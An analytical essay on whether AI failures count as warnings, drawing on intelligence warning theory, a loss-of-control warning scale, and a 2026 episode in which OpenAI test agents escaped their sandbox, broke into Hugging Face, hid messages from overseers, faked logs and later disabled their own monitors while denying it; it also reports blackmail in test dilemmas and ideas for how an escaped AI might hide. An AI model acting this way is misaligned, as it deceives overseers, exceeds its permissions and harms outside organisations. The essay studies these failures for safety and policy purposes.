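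At Armero, the officials responsible had a response available once the eruption had begun. They knew of it, and it was feasible, permitted, quick enough and clearly worth carrying out. Many residents did not know that they had to leave. On the strict version, the officials had a warning and many of the residents did not, which fairly describes what went wrong. On the separate-question view, there was one good warning, and the officials failed to pass it on or act on it. The same repairs follow from both descriptions.

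### Signs, messages and decisions

Intelligence analysts have separate words for the sign and the warning. Cynthia Grabo, who worked on warning for the US Department of Defense for 30 years, traces their method in *Warning Intelligence* to the Berlin blockade and the other crises of the late 1940s. Analysts listed things a country might do before going to war, which they called indicators. Evidence that the country was doing one of them was an indication, and the method became known as indications and warning. After North Korea's attack on the South in June 1950 took the agencies largely by surprise, they set up a committee that met weekly to review the indications and lasted 25 years.

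An indication is a symptom, and it can mislead. A warning, in Grabo's account, is a judgment that analysts deliver to a decision-maker, who has to receive it, recognise it as a warning and trust its source enough to act. She considers a warning useless if the analyst never communicates it. *(Re)defining Warning* (Proctor, 2023) quotes a stronger statement she made elsewhere: "warning does not exist until it has been conveyed to the policymaker". On the first statement, an uncommunicated warning is useless but still a warning, while on the second it is not a warning at all. The separate-question view and the strict version differ in the same way. Even Grabo's second statement requires only that the message reach the policymaker, not that the policymaker can act on it.

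Others in the field do include the response in their definition of a warning. John Bird, once the US intelligence community's senior officer for warning, said that "warning that comes too late is not warning, it is entertainment". Proctor, a researcher at the National Intelligence University, says every warning should go to someone with the authority or capability to act, early enough for that person to decide and carry out the decision. Proctor (2024) later described warning and response as a single process. But Proctor defines response broadly, to include a plan, a budget or a project to develop a capability that does not exist yet. An early sign of a danger with no known remedy would therefore count as a warning, provided somebody had the time and money to start looking for a remedy.

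Older usage of "warning" is less strict than Bird's remark suggests. During the Cold War, "tactical warning" meant notice that an enemy had begun to attack, and it could come at any time before the attack reached its target. Grabo still called this warning, although she wrote that it gives policymakers virtually no time to plan and thought that an intelligence service with nothing better to offer had failed.

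In Grabo's terms, the agents' use of the message board at OpenAI in May and June 2026 was an indication. The leaders who handled the outage in early July did not know about the board, so by that standard nobody had warned them of it. The executives whose employees had complained about security months before did receive a warning.

Governments often behave like those executives. *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (George and Holl, 1997) examines the gap between having notice of a coming conflict and acting on it. Early notice is essential to preventing a conflict, but it also presents leaders with choices they would rather avoid, which they can put off for a while by doubting the warning. This complicates the value-of-information argument, which takes the strength of the evidence as given. If people judge evidence partly by what it would oblige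 them to do, a danger with no tolerable response will be harder to believe in. The lack of a response would not make the sign any less true, but it could stop the sign from becoming a warning in Grabo's sense. The phrase "missed opportunity" also applies only where a government could have acted.

### Warning levels for loss of control

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (February 2026) apply indications and warning to AI in *AI Loss of Control Risk*. They wrote it for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, after two tabletop exercises and discussions with AI companies and researchers. They define loss of control as a hypothetical state in which an AI system has departed so far from its authorised limits that its operators can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the results. By this definition, the lack of an effective response is part of the danger, so a useful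 warning has to come before control is lost.

They chose seven indicators:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing other goals while appearing to cooperate
- manipulation of users, operators or other AI systems
- deception
- self-preservation, such as resisting shutdown
- unauthorised acquisition of resources, such as access to closed networks
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues an objective that only looked like the intended one in training
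- gradual drift away from safe behaviour

According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, people had already observed all seven in experiments or in real use. In one case from 2025, a coding assistant deleted a company's live database against explicit instructions and created more than 4,000 fake user records. It then told its operators, falsely, that they could not restore the data. The operators had relied on the system that caused the damage to tell them whether a response was available, and this delayed the recovery.

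The summary gives the number of warning levels as five, but both it and the full scheme list six, numbered from 0 to 5. The institute's later pages repeat the figure of five, and one refers to "five warning levels" from Level 0 to Level 5. The count may exclude Level 0 because that level describes normal operation.

| Level | Label | What people would observe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | No indications in research, testing or real use |
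| 1 | Low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | High | A consistent pattern of incidents across different uses, two or more indicators together, or indications that are growing more frequent or sophisticated |
| 4 | Severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm, or systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms |
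| 5 | Emergency | Control has broken down, corrective measures do not work and harm is occurring at scale, or a system has successfully pursued its own objectives with cascading effects |

The scheme also includes a threshold beyond which nobody can return a system to a safe state without destructive measures. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Ritika Verma said the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on the question "theoretically, can it be reversed?" People can still intervene and correct the system's course at Level 3, but at Level 4 they may start to lose that ability, and the system may already be working against its safety mechanisms.

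The institute's scale is almost the opposite of the graded version, because its warning level rises as responses stop working. The strict version would remove an uncorrectable Level 5 emergency from the scale, at least for an actor with nothing left to try. The scale makes sense if its levels measure how near and how serious the danger is, because an irreversible failure is worse than a reversible one. But it is awkward for deciding what to do, because the highest warning may come when people can do the least. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge this problem, writing that companies may already have deployed such systems at scale by Level 4, and that at critical levels people may have too little time to contain a failure after detecting it.

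The scale could therefore do the most good at its lower levels, but these depend heavily on testing, and models can often tell when they are being tested. In April, *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) matched the behaviour of an Anthropic model to the indicators without assigning a level. Anthropic had found that in about 29 per cent of the transcripts from its main behavioural tests, the model privately considered that it might be in a test. Seeing few warning signs at Level 0 or 1 is less reassuring if some of the models know they are being tested.

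The Institute for Security and Technology gave its first ratings on August 6, in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026). It placed three sets of incidents at Level 2. The first was the break-in at Hugging Face. The second came from Anthropic, which had reviewed 141,006 of its test runs and found six in which Claude models reached the open internet and got into the systems of three organisations. The third came from the UK AI Security Institute, whose cyber tests had produced 17 unsanctioned actions by AI agents. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer, who rejected the code.

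Level 2 looks low by the institute's own criteria. The institute found three indicators in the malicious code case: unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation. Its criteria list three indicators in a single case under Level 4 and two together under Level 3. Level 3 would also cover the Hugging Face break-in as the institute described it. One can argue for a rating below Level 4 because the incidents were not widespread and people could still reverse them, since Hugging Face shut the agents out and the maintainer refused the code. A rating below Level 3 is harder to defend. The institute explained its rating by saying that the behaviour had spread from tests to real systems and that all the incidents shared one indicator, unauthorised resource acquisition. It did not mention reversibility. It also issued the rating nearly three weeks before the outside researchers published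 their findings on the agents' motive.

A dispute over one level would matter more if each level came with instructions. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite Britain's terrorism threat levels as a model because security staff use them to decide what protective measures to take. Their own scheme describes what people would observe at each level but assigns no practical measures, which they left to later publications. In August the institute asked policymakers and developers to pay attention, ask questions and find out more, in effect asking them to look for a response. It also identified three conditions that all the incidents shared: the testers had switched off some safeguards, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. A developer could change at least the last two before its next test.

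Those changes would help contain the next agent, but they don't provide a plan for dealing with a system that has already escaped. Gruetzemacher (2026), of the Transformative Futures Institute, found extensive work on preventing loss of control and very little on how to respond afterwards. His proposed framework covers containing an AI system outside human control, neutralising the threat, and preparing infrastructure and institutions in advance to reduce the damage.

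## Warnings with no technical fix

An AI failure can be clear evidence of danger and still leave developers with no idea how to prevent the next one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think most AI failures are like this. They explain why in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The supplement's page on warning shots contrasts engineers who learned from a fatal spacecraft fire with alchemists who learned nothing from their poisoned colleagues.

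### Apollo 1 and the alchemists

A fire killed the three-man crew of Apollo 1 during a launch rehearsal on January 27, 1967. NASA's engineers understood every component of the spacecraft, so they could trace the fire to a probable cause, a wire with worn insulation beside a coolant pipe that tended to leak. Pure oxygen and flammable materials in the cabin made the fire worse. The crew had to vent the cabin before they could open the hatch, and the vent controls were behind the flames. NASA changed the design, and six of the seven crews it later sent to land on the Moon succeeded. Alchemists also had a warning when they saw colleagues go mad, but they did not know that the poison was mercury, so they did not know what to do differently.

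Yudkowsky and Soares put today's AI developers with the alchemists. Their argument has three premises:

1. An accident helps people make the next system safe only if they can work out from it what to change.
2. They can work this out only if they understand their craft and already have a design that nearly works.
3. AI developers have neither the understanding nor the design. When a model misbehaves, they retrain it until the behaviour is rare, without finding the cause.

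If all three are true, AI developers will not learn from accidents how to make the next system safe until the field changes a great deal. The supplement adds that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy mistake first, so any survivable accident will involve a much weaker system. Yudkowsky and Soares use this mainly to predict that the public will draw the wrong lesson. The difference in capability is just as serious for engineers, because their fix would have to work on a system far more capable than the one that failed.

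Yudkowsky and Soares still regard these failures as warnings. They list several, including models that tried to escape their servers in laboratory tests, and urge people to respond by not building superintelligence. These failures meet the strict version of the criterion only because not building something counts as a response.

### Remedies without explanations

The first premise is hard to dispute, since it concerns how to make the next system safe, not whether to build it. The second is too strong. NASA never established for certain what ignited the Apollo 1 fire. It removed much of the flammable material, replaced the pure oxygen in the cabin on the launch pad with an oxygen-nitrogen mix, and fitted a hatch that the crew could open outwards in seconds. These changes would have helped no matter what caused the spark. But NASA could make them with confidence because its engineers knew how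 fires burn.

People have also found remedies when they understood much less than that. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind gave six different treatments to six pairs of sailors with scurvy, and the pair who ate oranges and lemons recovered best. The Royal Navy began issuing lemon juice in the 1790s and nearly eliminated the disease, although nobody identified vitamin C until the twentieth century. Later it switched to West Indian limes, which contain much less of the vitamin, and scurvy returned on polar expeditions. Because the navy did not know which part of its remedy mattered, an apparently minor substitution ruined it.

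An alchemist could have run a trial like Lind's by comparing colleagues who handled mercury with those who did not. AI developers can run such trials far more easily, because they can put the same model through the same situation thousands of times and change one detail at a time. The second premise should therefore be weaker. Without an explanation, people may find a remedy, but they will not know when it will stop working. This is still a serious problem if a remedy found on today's models has to work on much more capable ones.

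### What developers know about causes

The third premise has two parts, that developers do not find causes and that they only retrain. OpenAI went further in its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, naming four patterns that contributed to the agents' behaviour: cheating to get a higher score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from one another. It traced some of these to training. Attempts to find hidden files or probe network settings had become more common during one of the training runs behind the research model, and the training had then reinforced them. OpenAI also believes the agents started leaving messages for one another because it had trained models to work in teams on other tasks.

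These are causes in a useful sense, though OpenAI said only that the reinforced behaviour "may have contributed" to the later break-in. They explain where a habit came from, but not what inside the model produces it or how much training would remove it. Yudkowsky and Soares want the second kind of explanation. They maintain that nobody has done or can do a detailed analysis of what goes wrong inside the model in, for example, sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. Yet a forum post from July 2026, *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, traces GPT-4o's sycophancy to OpenAI's decision to train the model on users' clicks on its thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI therefore knew what to stop doing, but this was not enough to fix the problem, because according to the post the model went on harming vulnerable users after the company had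 withdrawn the worst update.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains less about the causes of the company's own incidents. It attributes them to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The two alignment labels describe what the models did more than why they did it. Anthropic had described both problems in earlier system cards, the documents it publishes about each new model, so it had known about them for some time but had not managed to remove them.

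Even finding out what happened can be difficult. The outside researchers who spent six days at OpenAI had roughly 1,300 transcripts of agents' work to examine, enough text to fill about 10,000 novels. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that they relied on AI analysts and used $400,000 worth of computing credits from OpenAI. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, half-jokingly called the exercise a "slop-vestigation". Some of the AI analysts took on the point of view of the agents they were investigating. One partly excused an agent's use of stolen credentials because the agent had "approval from the board", which was the agents' own message board.

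Interpretability researchers, who study how a neural network's internal activity produces its behaviour, have become less ambitious. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. A year later Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. This partly supports the third premise. But the Anthropic team has moved towards investigating the causes of particular failures, which is closer to what NASA did after the fire than developing a complete theory of neural networks would be. Lindsey adds that the work is urgent because newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so investigators who only read what a model wrote will miss more of what it was doing.

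In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents had disabled safety monitors. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that on October 3 an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol switched off security alerts while repairing a testing system. It had instructions not to send messages on the company's chat app. Three days later an agent running GPT-6 Astra removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it had not. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation yet and could not tell whether the agents had followed instructions too zealously or had a tendency to evade monitoring. Clearer instructions would help with an overzealous agent but would do little about one that avoids oversight. OpenAI therefore did not know how to fix the cause, although it could still move the monitors out of the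 agents' reach.

### Containment, patches and fixes

Moving the monitors would be containment, which limits an incident without removing its cause, so the same failure can start again when containment ends. A patch stops the latest symptom from recurring in the same form, but the model may later fail in a slightly different way. A technical fix changes the AI system or its training to remove the cause. It should also prevent related failures, including in situations that nobody has tested.

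OpenAI responded to the outage in early July with a patch that lasted about a day. Over July 5 and 6 the company removed a shared password from new tests, blocked the routes the agents had exploited and restricted the requests they could make. Tests resumed on July 7. By July 8 the agents had found another way onto the internet and were leaving messages in folder names because they could no longer leave them in files. Each change addressed something the agents had done, but none affected their readiness to look for another route. Marcus's complaint in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that companies deal with AI problems by "afterthought, rather than forethought" fits that week well.

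The responses to the whole incident fall under all three heads:

| Response | Type | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face shuts out the agents and rebuilds its machines | Containment | The agents themselves and the tests they were taking |
| OpenAI stops the tests and quarantines the research model | Containment | The training methods that produced the model |
| OpenAI closes the security flaws that the agents used | Patch | Flaws that nobody has found yet |
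| OpenAI isolates its tests better and monitors models' written reasoning | Containment prepared in advance | The models' willingness to break out |
| OpenAI trains models to stop when a task is impossible, to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stay within their permissions | Attempted fix | Unclear until someone tests the models in new situations |

Whether the incident belongs in this category depends on which danger one has in mind. Jake Williams suspected a control failure in a testing lab, and anyone who shares that view can see a properly sealed lab as the remedy. For people who see the incident as evidence that agents will deceive whatever checks their work, a sealed lab would contain the problem without fixing it.

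Containment was harder for Hugging Face than the table suggests. According to Kahn and Forlini, the leading American models refused its defenders' requests for help, because analysing an attack looks a lot like preparing one. The defenders turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model made by the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download and run it, so they could use it on their own servers without sending sensitive data to another company. Sherman (2026) pointed out in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that a Chinese model had helped to defend one American company against another's model. In terms of the five conditions, using the American models was a feasible response, but their makers' rules did not permit it. The defence relied partly on a foreign company's decision to publish its model, and Hugging Face had no control over that decision.

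OpenAI's later changes took considerable time and computing power. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned runs on hold for longer. The new controls add about 20 per cent to the computing needed for parts of training. OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with access to tools. After a severe alert, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company is also spending more computing power on understanding how its systems reason, which amounts to searching for a technical fix.

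It is unclear how much of this the incident caused. OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and its August 26 statement also mentions the abilities of its forthcoming model. Most of the changes are containment measures. OpenAI found that agents were over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure when it ran them with the standing instructions and surrounding software of its public ChatGPT product. This impressive reduction comes from the setting in which the model runs. When developers remove such protections for a test, as OpenAI had, any tendencies the model has will matter again.

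### Can training remove the cause?

The best evidence that developers can do more than patch comes from Anthropic. In 2025 the company reported that AI models from across the industry sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considered three possible causes. Anthropic's training might have accidentally rewarded the behaviour, either in the part meant to make models safe or in the part meant to make them capable. Or the safety training might have had a gap, so that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI.

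They concluded that a gap in the safety training was mainly responsible for the bad behaviour. Nearly all of Anthropic's safety training for its Claude 4 models consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools, whereas in the dilemmas it was acting as an agent. Several results supported this conclusion. The model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if it were no longer the character that Anthropic had trained. Adding descriptions of tools to the safety training reduced the bad behaviour, even though the tools were useless for the training tasks. Further training by trial and error did not undo the improvements, which counted against the idea that such training had caused the problem.

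They then compared ways of closing the gap, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4. They first tried the obvious method, training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation in dilemmas like those in the test. This reduced the average rate of bad behaviour across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also showed the AI explaining its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1 per cent.

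Another set of examples did equally well with one twenty-eighth as much data. In these, a human user faced a dilemma and the AI only gave advice when asked, so the examples looked quite unlike the test. The model trained on them also did better on a broader assessment than the models trained on dilemmas like those in the test. In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, and on stories about admirable AIs. The model's rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent.

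A patch can remove a warning without reducing the danger. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on dilemmas resembling the test, and it hardly ever committed blackmail. In situations far from that training, though, it misbehaved much more often than later Claude models, which seem nearer to a fix. Kutasov and colleagues warned that training on the test may "narrowly fix the symptom without addressing the underlying problem". It also makes the test less useful for detecting the problem.

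This work contradicts the third premise as Yudkowsky and Soares state it. Kutasov and colleagues found a plausible cause and used it to choose a remedy, which worked beyond the cases they had trained on. Still, they describe several of the results as surprising, and small details mattered a great deal. When they left out one step, in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit the constitution more closely, the rate of bad behaviour was 19 per cent instead of about 1. This looks more like Lind's trial than NASA's investigation, because their explanation of why the remedy works is reasonable but not precise enough to predict where it will fail.

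AI systems can now do some of this trial and error. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, set AI researchers based on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. The AI researchers searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour and used the results to improve the method. Their best methods reduced all ten failures while largely preserving the models' abilities. The gains held on a test the AI researchers had not used and in models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers, given up to eight hours each, did worse. Because a faster search needs less lead time, some warnings that would have come too late for human researchers may now come early enough.

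Researchers already had good tests for these failures, but they would not start with one for an agent that removes its monitor for unknown reasons. Someone would have to work out what to measure before the search could start. Anthropic cautioned that its measures only approximate misbehaviour in real use, and that the experiment did not check whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. The step to a model 4.7 times larger is also fairly modest compared with the one that worries Yudkowsky and Soares.

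Two later pieces of evidence are less encouraging. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was already building many of its advances in alignment training into its next generation of models, but in October agents running GPT-6 models still weakened their monitoring. Two cases are too few to show how often the new training succeeds, but they rule out a complete fix. In December Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey was judging Anthropic's wider experience, whereas *Teaching Claude Why* reports what the company's better methods did on older models. The two are compatible, since some training carries over to new situations but developers cannot yet count on it.

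In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considered most current models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. If he is right, warnings about today's models often have at least a partial technical response, while warnings about superintelligence have none that anyone has shown to work.

### After control is lost

If a system has already escaped, retraining it is no longer possible, but people may still be able to contain it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) starts from the fact that an AI system needs data centres, networks and electricity, and that to last at a global scale it also needs factories and robots. Authorities could cut off its access to some of this physical infrastructure without knowing why the system had turned against its operators.

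He divides the measures into three classes. The mildest affect no more than a single data centre. The next class includes closing groups of data centres and cutting parts of the internet. The most severe is an emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure such as power grids, which could disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people. For accidents, such as AI systems interacting too fast for anyone to supervise, he recommends automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt trading when share prices collapse. For a system that deliberately resists, he recommends escalating steps that authorities keep in place until they are confident the threat is gone.

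Containment alone may not be enough. If authorities reconnect the network while the AI system survives somewhere, they face the same threat again. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that hides pieces of itself across a network of consumer devices, along with a program that reads the news and reassembles the AI once the emergency measures end. He calls removing such a system "threat neutralisation", and admits that one sure method would be to leave part of the shutdown in place indefinitely.

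The think tank RAND examined some of the more drastic responses in 2025, in Michael Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. Gruetzemacher summarises them as a worldwide internet shutdown, a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse to disable electronics, and specialised AI tools. One such tool would hunt down and destroy the rogue AI. Another, "digital vermin", would multiply through computer networks and compete with it for resources. All have serious drawbacks. Vermeer thought a complete internet shutdown would be particularly difficult, and he was unsure whether the vermin could compete with a rogue AI. The hunter would probably need as much freedom as its target, so it too might become impossible to control.

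None of these options is a technical fix, and several might do more harm than they prevent. Suppose a catastrophe would cause 100 units of harm, and shutting down the power grid would cause 50 but remove 90 per cent of the danger. A government should then shut down the grid only if it thinks the probability of catastrophe is above about 56 per cent. Few events short of the catastrophe itself would be such strong evidence. If stocks of food and medicine reduced the harm from the shutdown to 20 units, the threshold would fall to about 22 per cent. Gruetzemacher recommends such preparations partly because leaders are more likely to authorise a shutdown when they expect society to get through it.

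There may also be cases in which no shutdown would work. Gruetzemacher offers no response plan for these cases, only measures to take beforehand, such as physical switches that let people cut the power to energy infrastructure.

### Stopping without understanding

Well before that point, developers can stop. The alchemist could protect himself by closing his workshop, even without identifying mercury as the danger. A developer can likewise end a test, withdraw a model or decide not to train a larger one without knowing what caused a failure. If stopping counts as a technical response, every danger has one as long as developers still control the system.

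This objection is largely right, and it shows that the lack of a fix doesn't mean there was no warning. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the same point when they argue that humanity can decline to build superintelligence. But stopping is a form of containment, so it prevents harm only while it lasts. When work resumes, the cause is still there unless someone has used the time to remove it.

OpenAI provided a small example of how a stop can help. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that appeared when OpenAI staff began using a model trained for long tasks, and that earlier tests had not caught. The company paused access, used the failures to design new tests, training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. OpenAI did not need to understand the failures before pausing, but a developer that learned nothing from them would have to choose between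 staying stopped and taking the same risk again. For a single internal model, staying stopped might mean losing a few months' work. Companies would lose far more by stopping the development of more capable AI in general, and the losses would continue until someone found a fix.

Stopping a run also requires someone able and willing to order it. In late June the staff on call at OpenAI knew that agents were using the message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the test. They could have recommended stopping it without finding out why the agents behaved that way. The company has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Those rules apply only within OpenAI, so nobody outside the company gains the power to stop a run that its managers want to continue.

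## Warnings that no institution has the power to act on

Everyone who could have stopped OpenAI's tests in late June 2026 worked for OpenAI. An outside official would have needed authority, which consists of four powers: to be told about the agents, to investigate, to order a change or a halt, and to enforce the order. An official who lacks one of these powers may get little use from the others, since he cannot investigate an incident he has never heard of, and a company can ignore an order he cannot enforce.

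Missing authority is a failure of the permission condition. A legislature can supply it without any scientific discovery, though perhaps not within the lead time. This table sets out who held each power over a developer such as OpenAI when the agents broke into Hugging Face, and who held it in early December:

| Power | July 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| To be told | California, for incidents above a high threshold; the European Commission, which could not yet punish a failure to report | The same, but the Commission can now demand information and fine developers |
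| To investigate | Police and prosecutors, under general laws | Also the European Commission |
| To order a change or halt | The developer itself; the US Commerce Department, by stretching export law | Also the European Commission, at least for models on the EU market |
| To enforce the order | The Commerce Department, for export controls | Also the European Commission, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover |

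### The reporting threshold

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers of the most powerful models to notify the Governor's Office of Emergency Services of a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The notice goes to the state, not the public. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in identical words. Arnold and Llerena (2026) applied that definition to the Hugging Face incident in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*.

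The definition has four categories, and three of them require actual harm. The harm ranges from bodily injury to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage. The agents did nothing of the kind, so only the fourth category could apply. An incident belongs in it if three things are true:

1. The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
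2. It did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour.
3. The way it did so demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

In July it was doubtful that the first element was met. Nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had hidden what they were doing, and one could argue that they had only used every available means to solve their task. The second element was probably met, because the definition excludes only tests designed to elicit the deception itself, and OpenAI was testing for hacking. KQED, however, reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena thought the third element was the hardest to satisfy. Better autonomous hacking makes a catastrophe more likely, but so do most improvements in AI, and an incident with no injuries and limited financial damage is far less severe than one with mass casualties. They concluded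 that the laws arguably did not require a report.

California's Office of Emergency Services agreed. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, testified at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later said that SB 53 is not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

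Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the outside researchers published their accounts. Those accounts make the first element much easier to satisfy, because the agents had faked parts of their activity logs and tried to fool a scorer. The third element still depends on whether one sees the incident as a failure of laboratory security or as something worse.

The third element is also very close to the definition of a warning shot. Under these laws, a developer whose model has deceived it without hurting anyone must report the incident only if it points to a much larger danger. Gwern remarked that a warning shot is a conclusion, and here the developer must draw that conclusion before it has to tell the state anything, though it has obvious reasons not to draw it. Arnold and Llerena object that reports are meant to help people find out whether an incident indicates increased risk, so a law should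 not require anyone to know this beforehand. They would have developers report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's view of the risk, such as unexpected behaviour or a security failure.

California could have had a stronger law. In 2024 state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Eight of the state's members of Congress objected that the risks were hypothetical, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which left out both requirements. Wiener told Mission Local he believed his earlier bill would have covered the Hugging Face incident. Nobody can test that opinion, but mandatory audits would at least have given outsiders a chance of learning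 about the agents in May or June. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 and have since called for a stronger SB 53.

### What a report would have been worth

A lower threshold would have given California more information, but it is less clear how the state would have used it. Arnold and Llerena write that "information is only as valuable as the actions it informs." If reports sit in a state agency with little authority, society bears the burden of reporting and gets few of the benefits. The construction company is in the same position if the spy's report arrives after it has submitted its bid.

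The dates of the Hugging Face incident show how much depends on the threshold, the deadline and the power to act. Suppose SB 53 had required OpenAI to report unauthorised internet access by its agents within the same 15-day limit. If the 15 days had started when a team noticed the problem in late May, the notice would have been due by mid-June, about four weeks before the break-in. If they had started with the monitoring alert of June 27, it would have been due on July 12, around the time of the break-in. If they had started on July 20, when OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, it would not have been due until August 4, two weeks after newspapers reported the incident.

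Only the first of these dates would have left the state much time, and SB 53 gave its officials no power to halt a test. A prompt and detailed report could still have been a warning to them, even on the strict version of the criterion, because an official who cannot act can often tell someone who can. Officials might have called a federal agency, asked OpenAI awkward questions or, if the law allowed it, alerted companies that the agents might attack. Each of these would be a response, though much weaker than an order.

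An institution that cannot act on a warning may also be legally barred from passing it on. Arnold and Llerena note that some state laws restrict the sharing of what states learn from assessments of companies' internal use of AI, and they worry that important findings could stay within an agency in Illinois. They expect the federal government to take the lead on loss of control and national security, because states often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy. A state's right to receive information is therefore most useful when the state may also share it.

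The reports would also need more detail. Existing state laws require little more than the date of an incident and a brief summary. In July, such a report would not have shown how hard the test environment was to escape, whether OpenAI had seen similar behaviour before, or how it planned to restart the tests. Officials need this information to decide whether to act, and they need investigative powers to get it.

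### Investigation by permission

The fullest outside account of the incident came from researchers OpenAI had invited, and the company limited what they could study. They agreed to examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had seen irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Mission Local quotes Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, as saying that they "did a good job" but did not really address OpenAI's organisational failures. An official with the power to compel evidence would have started with those failures, because they determine whether the company can be trusted to act on the next alert.

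California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation. House Democrats sent OpenAI and Anthropic letters with a total of 51 signatures, asking how the agents had escaped and who was watching, according to The Next Web's *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*. Companies do not have to answer letters from members of Congress, and the members' demands for OpenAI's records have had little success.

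Punishment is uncertain too. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the incident would produce something like a criminal indictment with a confession attached. But the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies only to people who knew the facts that made their access unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, who used to run a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, that he would not consider charges under the current law. Another lawyer, Elimu Kajunju, thought only the first company could plead ignorance, because after several such hacks every developer knows what its agents might do. If courts accept this, each incident makes the existing law apply a little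 more widely. The Federal Trade Commission might also treat the hacks as an unfair or deceptive trade practice, but that argument is also untested.

### The European Commission and the research exemption

In July the European Union had broader rules than California but could not enforce them. Its AI Act had imposed obligations on developers of general-purpose AI models since 2025. The European Commission gained the power to investigate those developers, order corrective measures and impose fines only on August 2, 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The break-in had happened about three weeks earlier.

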